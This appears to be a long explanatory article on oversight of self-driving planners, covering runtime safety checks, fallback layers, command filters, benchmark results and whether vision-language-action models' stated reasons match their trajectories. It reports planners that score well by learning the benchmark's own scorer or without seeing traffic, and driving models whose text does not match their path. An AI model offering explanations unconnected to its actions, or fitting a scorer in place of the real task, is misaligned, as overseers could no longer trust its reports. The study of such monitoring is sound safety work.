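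*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, proposes verifying every planned trajectory while the car drives. In another paper, Pek notes that existing methods were too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second or more. The workload also varies with the number of road users nearby. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, describes a program that computes a rough, cautious answer first and refines it if time remains. If the program runs out of time, it may reject a good plan, but it doesn't have to approve an unchecked one.

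### What happens after a failed check

A program can sometimes repair a plan instead of discarding it. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, the car would have hit a stationary obstacle after 2.4 seconds. Their program calculated that the car could keep to the plan for up to 2.0 seconds and still avoid the obstacle by full braking, acceleration or steering. It kept the trajectory up to that point and searched for a new continuation.

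Repairing a trajectory took 57 milliseconds on average, compared with 511 for replanning it entirely. At a T-junction, repair took 66 milliseconds, while full replanning exceeded the one-second limit. The tests ran in Python, so the advantage may shrink with a planner as fast as Frenetix's C++ version. An investigator can also see from a repaired trajectory where the original plan ends and the correction begins.

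An optimiser can also adjust the whole trajectory. In *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, Gariboldi, Corno and Jin (2024) use one to move a network's output back within the road and away from obstacles. They treat collision avoidance as a soft constraint, so the optimiser may return a trajectory that still collides. In that case, the program uses the previous trajectory, which may no longer suit the traffic. They report that the design performed stably on a small shuttle bus in real traffic, especially below 15 km/h. The bus has a top speed of 30 km/h, so those drives give little evidence of how the design would perform on faster roads.

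When the network's trajectory fails the checks, SafetyNet uses a separate fallback planner. Using a method like that of Werling and colleagues, the planner generates lane-following candidate trajectories. These include holding a speed, keeping a distance and making an emergency stop. The program runs the same checks on each candidate and picks the one closest to the network's trajectory. Vitelli and colleagues compared the network with and without this fallback layer in simulations based on recorded city driving.

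| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer removed 95% of the collisions but made the driving more hesitant. The network alone had a collision every 11 miles, and with the layer the car still had one about every 217 miles. This is strong evidence that the checks helped this network. The count is strict because it includes any gap below 5 cm, but it is also lenient because other simulated road users could slow down to avoid the car.

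Collisions stayed rare with the layer even when the network had trained on less than 50 hours of driving instead of 300. An investor who saw only the combined result could mistake a poor network for a good one. The share of time the fallback is in control, about 7.9% on public roads in San Francisco, reveals more about the network. Human safety drivers supervised those drives, which covered a little over 150 miles. At the simulated rate, that distance would produce only 0.7 collisions on average, so the road test was too short to confirm the improvement.

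A planner that compares many candidate trajectories can apply the checks earlier. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a filter that removes unsafe candidates before a learned model scores the rest. The planner then does not need to replace the trajectory it chooses, and a log of the rejected candidates would show which options the model never scored.

NVIDIA's design runs two complete stacks, one classical and one built around a reasoning model. Each produces a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time. NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described the design in a September 2026 talk, which Nikkei Business (日経ビジネス) covered in a sponsored event report, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). A partner at PwC Consulting said at the same event that combinations of rule-based safety constraints and end-to-end networks had become the mainstream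 of development.

The report gives neither NVIDIA's selection rule nor any test results. Arbitration helps only when at least one of the two trajectories is good and the layer can identify it. If both stacks fail to detect the same van, both trajectories are bad. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) gives an explicit rule for a related design, in which several driving behaviours compete. Each behaviour must submit a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. The program checks the planned trajectory against the vehicle's limits and the traffic rules, and it checks the fail-safe trajectory against everything other road users might do.

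### Filtering single commands

A filter can check a network's commands even if the network doesn't output a trajectory. It only has to establish whether a safe manoeuvre will remain after the next command. As PilotNet's example showed, a steering angle of 2 degrees could belong to a bend, a lane change or the start of a crash, but the filter can prevent the crash without working out which manoeuvre the network has begun.

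Krasowski and colleagues define this test recursively. For a situation *s* and a command *a*,

$$\varphi(s,a)=1\quad\text{if, for every possible next situation }s',\quad s'\text{ is safe and }\varphi(s',a')=1\text{ for some }a'$$

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method for robots in general that attaches a complete fail-safe trajectory to one step of the intended motion. If the combination passes the safety check, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed. The Munich group applies the same reasoning to cars.

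The author calculated how such a filter would treat the 2-degree command. A car 1.8 m wide starts in the middle of a straight 3.5 m lane at 15 m/s, with 85 cm between it and the line on each side. The filter assumes that the car can steer back with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². After five commands of 0.1 seconds each, the car is 35 cm off centre and would reach 60 cm before steering back stopped its sideways movement, so the filter allows all five. After a sixth, it would reach 86 cm, so the filter refuses that command. No single command was unusual, but the filter still stops the car from crossing the line. On a bend with a radius of 80 m, the same commands would all pass.

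The network therefore doesn't have to output a trajectory for a filter to prevent collisions or lane departures. The distance rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety likewise limits acceleration using only the present gap and speeds. A fail-safe trajectory must still exist, but the filter can construct it. That trajectory shows what the car could do in an emergency but not what the network will do, so a monitor can't use it to check whether the car will restore its following distance within three seconds.

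Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. It computes where all available commands could take the car and rules out those that might lead to an obstacle. The researchers tested it on a highway-driving task, two drone tasks and a small physical racing car. To save computing time during the drive, they calculated sets of reachable states in advance, including 60 for the highway task.

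On the highway task, the filter looked only 0.8 seconds ahead, which is less time than a car needs to stop at most road speeds, so passing its test doesn't by itself prove that the car can stop safely afterwards. The researchers also warn that a filter often finds no safe option if it assumes one constant command for the whole period, so they let the command vary during that time.

### Interventions and their cost

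Filters differ in how they handle unsafe commands. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacing an unsafe command with a safe one, projecting it to the nearest safe value, and masking, which restricts the policy to safe commands from the start. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each, on a pendulum and a simulated drone. All the filtered policies stayed safe, while unfiltered ones still broke the safety limits after training had converged.

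On the drone task, replacement intervened much less often than the other two approaches and earned more reward on average. One reason may be that the nearest safe command often leaves the system at the edge of what is safe, so the next command needs correcting too. In the steering example, if the filter lets the car drift as far as possible, the car must then steer back almost as hard as it can. The result may not carry over to cars, which must deal with moving traffic. The main test also replaced unsafe commands with random safe ones, which passengers would not tolerate. Using a fixed fail-safe command was also among the best methods when training penalized each intervention.

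*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses simulated cars to show how much the choice of safeguard matters. It compares two safeguards for the same rule-based driver, both of which can brake or change lane. One uses reachable sets, while the other is learned and takes account of the driver's own ability to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 simulated km | Reachable-set safeguard | Learned safeguard |
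|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Hard braking | 95.5 | 3.9 |
| Collisions | 8.2 | 6.0 |

Dangerous situations were more common in the simulations than in ordinary driving, for which the researchers estimate 4.1 collisions per million kilometres with the reachable-set safeguard and 2.4 with the learned one. The learned safeguard also did better on every other measure, but it offers no proof of safety, and engineers cannot tell directly why it did not intervene. The reachable-set safeguard did not prevent all collisions either, which shows that a set-based method guarantees safety only if its assumptions and fallback manoeuvre fit the situation.

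It remains unclear whether trajectory checks or command filters intervene less, because none of these studies ran both on the same car in the same traffic, and their measures differ. SafetyNet's 7.9% is a share of driving time, the safeguards' figures are events per distance, and Krasowski and colleagues count corrected steps. A command filter can wait until the last moment at which a safe manoeuvre is still possible, so it should intervene rarely but sharply. A trajectory check can reject a bad plan seconds earlier, when gentle braking is enough, but it will also reject some plans that the network would have corrected itself.

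The amount of computation depends mainly on how the program finds safe commands. Krasowski and colleagues report that one exact method of computing safe states becomes impractical beyond about four variables, which is barely enough to describe one car's position, heading and speed. The set-based methods used in Munich scale much better. Checking one command against one fail-safe manoeuvre takes less computation than mapping every safe command, but it gives the policy fewer alternatives.

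Filters can also affect what a policy learns. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) describes a simulated lane-keeping task in which a filter reversed the steering whenever the car was about to leave the road. It reports that the policy came to rely on the filter and drove close to failure. Penalising interventions during training, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend, discourages this reliance. An engineer can test for it by switching the filter off in simulation and counting the crashes.

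### What can pass every check

If perception misses the parked van, a trajectory through the van can pass every check, because the program finds nothing there. Set-based methods allow for measurement errors only within stated bounds, and a missing object exceeds any such bound. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe car would also need a verified perception system. Allowing for hidden areas doesn't solve this, because the detector may fail to recognise a van in full view of the camera.

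Wrong predictions caused some of SafetyNet's remaining failures. In one simulated case, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory passed that vehicle too closely. Worst-case rules reduce this risk but do not remove it. If the front car in the earlier 40.4 m example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², it stops in 5 m less distance, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h).

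The tracking controller may also fail to follow a good plan. Khaitan and colleagues address this with a controller designed to keep the car inside a "tube" around its planned path despite disturbances. They estimate the size of the disturbances from the car's earlier driving. If the car may stray 20 cm from its path, a planned gap of 0.9 m beside the van leaves at least the required 0.7 m. But if the earlier driving included no ice and the car now slides a metre on it, the car hits the van even though the logged trajectory passed every check.

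## Learned and rule-based planners on driving benchmarks

A manufacturer might accept a planner that is harder to check if it drove much better. Researchers compare planners on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of driving scenes scored by the same program. Until 2023, most papers on learned planners compared them only with each other, because researchers assumed that hand-written rules would fail in unfamiliar traffic.

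### A rule-based winner in 2023

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested this assumption on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. Planners receive a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so the test leaves out perception. In closed-loop tests, other vehicles either replay their recorded motion or react by a simple car-following rule. The closed-loop score, out of 100, combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and an at-fault collision usually reduces it to zero. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches what the human driver did.

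Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, extends the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, *s*\* a safety margin and *a* the highest acceleration. An engineer sets the exponent δ by hand. With *a* = 1 m/s², δ = 4 and *s*\* = 15 m, a car at 10 m/s with a target of 12 m/s speeds up at 0.27 m/s² when the gap is 30 m and slows at 0.48 m/s² when the gap is 15 m.

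PDM-Closed finds a route on the map, takes the lane centre along it, and assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction. It applies the car-following formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the lane centre and along lines 1 m to either side. For each of these 15 proposals, it simulates four seconds of driving, including the tracking controller's errors, and scores the result for traffic rules, progress and comfort. The car follows the proposal with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds.

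The researchers compared planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

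Even the plain car-following formula drove better than the best learned planner. PDM-Open, a small network given the lane centre and the car's recent motion but nothing about other traffic, matched the human recordings best. In closed loop, its small errors added up until the car left the road.

The 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged all three scores, so a winner had to do well at both tasks. An early version of PDM-Hybrid beat 24 other teams with an average of 90. PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's trajectory and adds a network's corrections to the rest. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole trajectory, the score in reacting traffic fell from 92 to 58. nuPlan's tracking controller uses only the first two seconds of the plan, so corrections after that point raise the open-loop score without changing how the car drives. As Gariboldi and colleagues point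 out, the car follows the rule-based path. A monitor that checked the full eight seconds would mostly be checking a prediction of what a human driver would do.

PDM-Closed had an advantage in this test because its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's. It also cannot change lanes, and it can offset its path by at most 1 m. Passing the parked van in the opening example requires 1.9 m, so PDM-Closed would have to wait behind it. Its high average score suggests that few of the scenarios required such a manoeuvre.

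### Matching a recording without looking at the road

Open-loop scores were misleading on real camera data too. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues studied nuScenes, the recorded drives on which researchers had tested UniAD and many of its successors. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and a navigation command, without camera images. Its plans were on average 0.35 m from the human driver's path. UniAD averaged 0.46 m when its planner also received the car's own motion, and 1.03 m when it did not. Continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an average distance of 0.83 m.

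The car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and in those cases its current motion nearly determines its path over the next three seconds. Li and colleagues gave VAD, another jointly trained system, blank images in place of all its camera input. Its perception failed completely, but its plans hardly changed. When they set the input speed to 100 m/s, the plans became absurd.

Cameras did help planners stay on the road, which the usual scores didn't measure. Plans from Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras, crossed the edge of the road in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD. This fits PARA-Drive's finding that a network without cameras does badly mainly on turns and lane changes.

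### How NAVSIM and Bench2Drive score driving

NAVSIM uses real camera recordings but leaves out scenes in which holding a constant speed is enough. As *S2Planner* (2026) explains, the planner sees each scene once and outputs a four-second trajectory. A simulated car then tracks it while other road users replay their recorded motion. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

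*NC* measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, *DAC* whether it stays on the drivable area, *EP* its progress, *TTC* whether it keeps enough time to collision, and *C* comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, and researchers report the result as a percentage. An otherwise faultless plan with 80% progress scores 92, and one with no progress still scores 58. According to *MORE* (2026), the program that scores learned planners measures their progress against a safe upper limit that it estimates with PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from 2023.

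The second version adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between successive plans. *SimWAM* (2026) notes that a planner gets full marks on any term where the human driver scored zero. A harder set called navhard has 450 real scenes and a second stage. In that stage, the planner receives artificial images from positions it might have reached, and other traffic reacts to the car.

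Even so, a planner can do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner, with stored image features from earlier drives at the same place. The resulting planner, MemoryDrivoR, had information about the road but not about the current traffic. It scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memory. On navhard, it scored 45.0 against DrivoR's 46.7. MemoryDrivoR can score well because the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver had already begun to brake, and cautious driving avoids most other trouble for four seconds.

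Bench2Drive is harder to pass this way. It runs in closed loop in the CARLA simulator on 220 short routes, five for each of 44 situations, such as a vehicle cutting in. The car also starts from a standstill, so its initial motion doesn't indicate what to do. MemoryDrivoR completed 9.5% of routes without an infraction, while DrivoR completed 30.5%.

The drawback is limited realism, since both the images and the traffic are artificial. The two main measures, driving score and success rate, also leave out comfort. A version of DrivoR without cameras or memory had the highest comfort score of any system Löwens and colleagues list, but it completed only 2.4% of the routes.

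On Bench2Drive, the trajectory version of Wu and colleagues' TCP has a driving score of 59.9 and the control-command version 30.5, according to Zhang and colleagues' *Perception in Plan*. In Wu and colleagues' own earlier test, the control-command version had a small lead.

### Standings in late 2026

Planners that combine learning with rules now lead on nuPlan. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compares published results with those of a new version of the lattice planner described earlier, which generates polynomial trajectories in road-aligned coordinates.

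| Planner | Val14, replayed | Val14, reacting | Hard set, replayed | Hard set, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner (rules) | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| CaRL (learned) | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
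| PLUTO (learned, with rules) | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |

The two Diffusion Planner rows give the cleanest evidence because they show the same learned planner with and without rules. The rules added about 3 to 4 points in replayed traffic and 10 to 13 in reacting traffic. PDM-Closed scores low on the hard set partly because the set's designers chose scenarios that it handles badly. *GRID-Planner* (2026), a newer learned planner without added rules, reached 82.6 on Val14 and 71.2 on the hard set in reacting traffic. That is still well below the lattice planner.

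Purely learned planners can still score nearly as well as rule-based ones. CaRL, the reinforcement-learning driver whose CARLA version outputs steering and acceleration, scores within two points of the rule-based PDM-Closed on Val14. But unfamiliar roads may widen the gap again. *Dash2Sim* (2026) found that in simulated roadworks with replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scored 20 to 35 points higher than purely learned planners, though it drove very conservatively. PLUTO, which includes a rule-based safety mechanism, scored highest.

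On NAVSIM, learned planners have overtaken PDM-Closed, even though they work from sensor data and PDM-Closed receives exact object positions. The larger version of DriveSTA, described in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has the highest score on the first version of the benchmark, 95.6.

| Driver | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
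| Human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| MemoryDrivoR | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| DrivoR | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| DriveSTA-Scale | 99.3 | 99.1 | 93.4 | 95.6 |

DriveSTA-Scale scores higher than the human drivers because it makes more progress. The humans had no at-fault collisions and never left the road, and nearly all the points they lost were for progress. A score above their 94.8 therefore does not mean that a planner drives more safely than a person. DriveSTA-Scale's lead of 0.1 over the runner-up, FPD-Drive-Pro, is also weak evidence that it performs better, because Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result on the test scenes.

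On the harder navhard set, learned planners have only matched rule-based ones. DriveZero-Scale has the highest score in Rao and colleagues' comparison, at 57.1, while Löwens and colleagues list the rule-based PDM-Closed at 56.6.

SimLingo, a vision-language system, is the highest-scoring camera-based entry in Löwens and colleagues' August 2026 table of Bench2Drive results, with a driving score of 85.9 and a success rate of 66.8%. UniAD scored 45.8 and 16.4%. LEAD, which receives exact data from the simulator, scored 97.0 and 92.3%. Its higher scores than SimLingo's may come from better information, better planning or both. The table includes only a selection of systems and omits PDM-Closed.

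### Training on the scorer

Most of the leading NAVSIM planners now do more than copy the one trajectory that a human drove. DriveSTA generates 64 candidates, refines them, predicts a score for each and picks the highest-scoring one. Other planners choose from a fixed set of trajectories. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes one such planner for nuPlan, which ranks the trajectories in its library. Both approaches broadly follow the method of the 2010 lattice planner, but use a neural network to score the trajectories.

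The network learns to score trajectories from a rule-based program. For each training scene, Rao and colleagues bent and stretched the human trajectory into thousands of alternatives, then ran NAVSIM's scoring rules on them. The rules gave 49% of these alternatives a perfect score and 34% a score of zero. The best became examples for the trajectory generator to copy, while the scorer trained on both good and bad ones, including crashes. DriveZero instead trains a camera-based network to copy a reinforcement-learning driver that has exact scene data.

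When such a planner beats PDM-Closed, the result therefore doesn't show that learning is better than rules. People wrote the rules that decided which trajectories counted as good, and the network learned to apply them without exact scene data. It also trained on the formula later used to score it. PDM-Closed had the same kind of advantage on nuPlan. Look's lattice planner selects trajectories with its own costs, but Look tuned the weights of those costs against the official nuPlan score.

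Training does little to teach the planner anything the scorer doesn't measure. No term in NAVSIM's first version directly rewards distance from a parked van, so a plan that clears it by 20 cm can score as well as one that leaves room for a door to open. In 55% of the scenes that yielded usable alternatives, at least one alternative scored higher than the human's trajectory. When the human scored below 95, the lost points were almost always for progress, so training favours driving further than the human did. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as valid as the scorer, and that replayed traffic cannot show how other road users would respond to a different plan.

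*Learning from Mistakes* trains its planner on the benchmark's own scenarios and then tests it on them, so the planner's gains on the benchmark are weak evidence that it would drive better on new roads.

A benchmark not used in training gives a fairer test. One such benchmark, HUGSIM, renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives, adds other cars and runs in closed loop. On the same 436 scenarios, DrivoR scored 35.3 and UniAD 32.1, so DrivoR's 10-point lead on NAVSIM shrank to about 3. WA-JEPA, which predicts the coming scene together with the car's motion, scored 44.9, although it is two points behind DrivoR on NAVSIM. DriveSTA kept its advantage on a different set of 345 HUGSIM episodes, where its larger version had the highest average in Rao and colleagues' comparison.

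### Changing only the planner

Look also used HUGSIM to test planners without exact scene data. The experiment kept UniAD's trained perception fixed and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn, none of which received a detailed map. Nine scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven lower. The best searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimises the trajectory. It raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, with a standard error of 1.4 on the gain.

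UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. Against cars that steered at the vehicle, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's. Of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route in 31. In those 31 runs, UniAD's perception was good enough and its planner was at fault.

The result shows that explicit planning need not reduce performance, even with imperfect perception, but not that every textbook planner is good enough. The winner on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on Val14, and most of the others drove more slowly than UniAD's planner and covered less of the route. UniAD is also old by 2026 standards, and nobody has run the same test using the perception of a current leading system.

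Fixed code can also help when it runs after a learned planner instead of replacing it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that adding a layer of such code to VAD raised its driving score by 13.6 points over 220 routes and cut collisions from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the layer's progress term reduced collisions from 10 to 2 but lowered the driving score from 64 to 53, because the car completed less of each route.

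### No marks for transparency

These benchmarks measure driving, not transparency. PDM-Closed would keep its score if it deleted its 15 proposals and their ratings after every decision, and DriveSTA would not raise its score by publishing its 64 proposals. MemoryDrivoR scored higher than PDM-Closed on NAVSIM with no view of the traffic, so a good score does not show that a planner responded to the vehicles around it. Guan and colleagues add that papers often leave out the tracking controller and safety code around a network, which can affect closed-loop results as much as the network does.

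One term in NAVSIM's second version is relevant to checking a planner. "Extended comfort" measures how well successive plans agree, and a plan is a poor forecast of where the car will go if the next plan contradicts it. When Rao and colleagues added training data to an unrefined version of DriveSTA, its overall navhard score rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but its extended comfort in the second stage fell from 70.6 to 32.3. PDM-Closed scored 29.7 on the same term, so a planner with readable rules can also keep changing its plan. The term has a weight of only 2 in 16, so a planner can easily rank first even if it keeps changing its plans.

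## What a readable trajectory leaves unexplained

A car on a city street plans to move 1.5 m to the left over three seconds. A program can check the whole movement in advance. The sideways acceleration peaks at just under 1 m/s², the path stays inside the lane, and the gap to the kerb is ample. One network might have planned this movement because a cyclist was riding near the kerb. Another might have planned it in response to the cyclist's shadow, because nearly all the cyclists in its training data were filmed on sunny days. Both networks output the same curve and pass the same checks.

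This is the main objection to treating a readable trajectory as an explanation. The second network would drive straight on and pass the cyclist too closely on an overcast day, and it might swerve towards oncoming traffic on a sunny day to avoid a lamp post's shadow. The objection is weaker for planners that pick a trajectory by comparing costs, because an engineer can recompute the choice, at least down to the point where a cost depends on a network's estimate.

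### Work that needs only the plan

Much of oversight doesn't require knowing why a planner chose its trajectory. If the car's perception has located the cyclist, a runtime check would reject the straight path on the overcast day, and a fallback planner would take over. The cyclist is equally safe whichever network is driving, as long as the perception used for the check doesn't also rely on shadows.

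Recorded trajectories may not show how the car will behave in new scenes. Suppose 19 of every 20 cyclists in a company's test drives cast a clear shadow. The two networks would behave differently in only one pass out of 20, and the recorded trajectories might look like those of a good driver with an occasional lapse. But in a month of grey weather, the second network would fail on almost every pass.

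Engineers also need to know the cause of a fault to repair it. An engineer who learns that the car passed a cyclist too closely may add more recordings of cyclists to the training data. If the fault arose because the original recordings came from sunny days, and the new ones do too, the retrained network will probably have the same fault. NVIDIA's engineers had every trajectory that PilotNet planned in 2019, but they still needed a special drive along a stretch of highway to discover that the network was following distortions in the images.

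A log of the trajectory and the cyclist's position is enough to establish that the car left a gap of only 40 cm. It doesn't establish the cause, which has to be known to divide the blame among whoever chose the training data, whoever set the minimum gap and whoever approved the tests, and to decide whether other cars with the same software are safe to drive.

### Named concepts in Motional's planner

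One attempt to supply reasons is CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), which Motional, a robotaxi company, and researchers at MIT published in *Nature* in September 2026. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) describe it in an earlier preprint.

A learned planner condenses sensor data into a numerical summary of the surroundings that people cannot read, and its last part turns this summary into a trajectory. CW-Net goes between these two stages. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News) explains that CW-Net classifies the summary into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use these concepts when it chooses the trajectory, and the system displays them while the car drives. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and also trained it to imitate the original planner's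 decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners on a benchmark.

A display in PARA-Drive can show a van that had no effect on the plan. In CW-Net, the displayed concepts feed into the plan, and Tomov writes that the planner acts only on them, which would make them causes of the trajectory. They may still be an incomplete explanation, because models of this general type can use learned information beyond their named concepts, a problem MIT News calls information leakage. For example, a score of 0.71 instead of 0.70 for "close to cyclist" could carry information about the width of the lane to the rest of the network.

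A concept can also contribute to causing the plan even when it describes the road incorrectly. In the preprint, CW-Net's average F1 score was 0.31 out of 1. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that are detected. If the two shares were equal, each would be 31%.

In the first road test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers disproved this by removing the cone, after which the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. This gave the engineers something specific to investigate, but they still had to find out why an empty road produced that concept. Tomov attributes it to the planner's training data.

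In the second test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time. The driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but the display indicated that it had not. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency-braking system stopped the car. Plotting that trajectory against the cyclist's position would have revealed the danger just as well, so this case partly supports the view that a readable plan is enough. But the concepts also showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, which suggested that it would make the same mistake with other cyclists.

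In the third test, which concerned the concept "close to another vehicle", Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net whose explanations they acknowledge may be less faithful. All three tests took place on a closed course with an experimental planner that had known gaps, so they show that the method can expose faults but not how often it would do so in a mature system.

### A sentence with every trajectory

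Other developers have the system write its reasons in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a driving output. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision-language model writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A second network generates 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second, which fixed equations turn into a 6.4-second trajectory. A runtime check can test this trajectory like any other.

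The sentences in the training data are written by a fixed procedure. A labeller, either a person or an automatic system, first records the factors that influenced the driver's decision, using only what was visible before the decision. NVIDIA's researchers ruled out later events because explanations in older datasets sometimes cited things the driver could not yet have seen. The labeller then picks at most one decision about speed and one about sideways movement from a list of 15, which includes the "in-lane nudge", a temporary offset within the lane to gain clearance. Finally, the factors and decisions are combined in a sentence.

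This procedure produces more precise sentences, but they describe why the recorded car probably moved as it did. A model trained on them learns what a labeller would write about such a scene. If a shadow caused the model's own trajectory, nothing in this training would make it mention the shadow. NVIDIA adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which, according to the abstract of *Alpamayo-R1*, enforces consistency between the reasoning and the action.

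In its 2026 guide to a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA presents the trajectory as the "what" and the text as the "why". The model's text scored 0.433 on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 0.414 for its predecessor and 0.502 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.5. The benchmark compares the text with reference labels, so a high score does not mean the text matches the model's trajectory.

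### Text that agrees with the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested whether a model's trajectory matches its text. They took scenes in which the text specified a move to the left or right and checked on which side the trajectory ended.

| Model and dataset | Scenes that matched | Typical distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
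|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model, also produced sentences that matched its path in 66 of 74 scenes on the PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, but the test may have missed some of their matches. A car that nudges left around a truck and returns to its lane within six seconds finishes with almost no sideways offset. If the road also bends to the right, the path ends on the right and the test counts an accurate sentence as a contradiction. Measuring the largest offset from the lane centre in road-aligned coordinates would avoid both problems.

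A program could compare the text with the trajectory while the car drives and raise an alarm when they conflict. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies such monitors and points out a practical obstacle: the text usually refers to things in the scene, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. To test "stop before the crosswalk", the monitor needs the crosswalk's location, so it depends on perception again.

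An alarm of this kind could be useful even if the text had no influence on the driving, because two conflicting outputs from one model suggest that something is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and its text and trajectory could both follow from that instruction without affecting each other. Also, when Alpamayo 2 Super labels recordings for training other models, it receives the car's future path by default and writes a reason for it. These reasons could match the path every time even though they played no part in choosing it.

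### Changing the text and keeping the scene

To find out whether the text affects the trajectory, researchers have to change the text and nothing else. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in text, calls for such tests. It also warns that developers who shorten the reasoning to save time may keep the improvement in driving but lose the link between the reasons and the action.

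Manalu and colleagues carried out such tests on four models. Each model first writes a text *c* and then produces a trajectory *a* from both the text and the original input *x*, which includes the camera images:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

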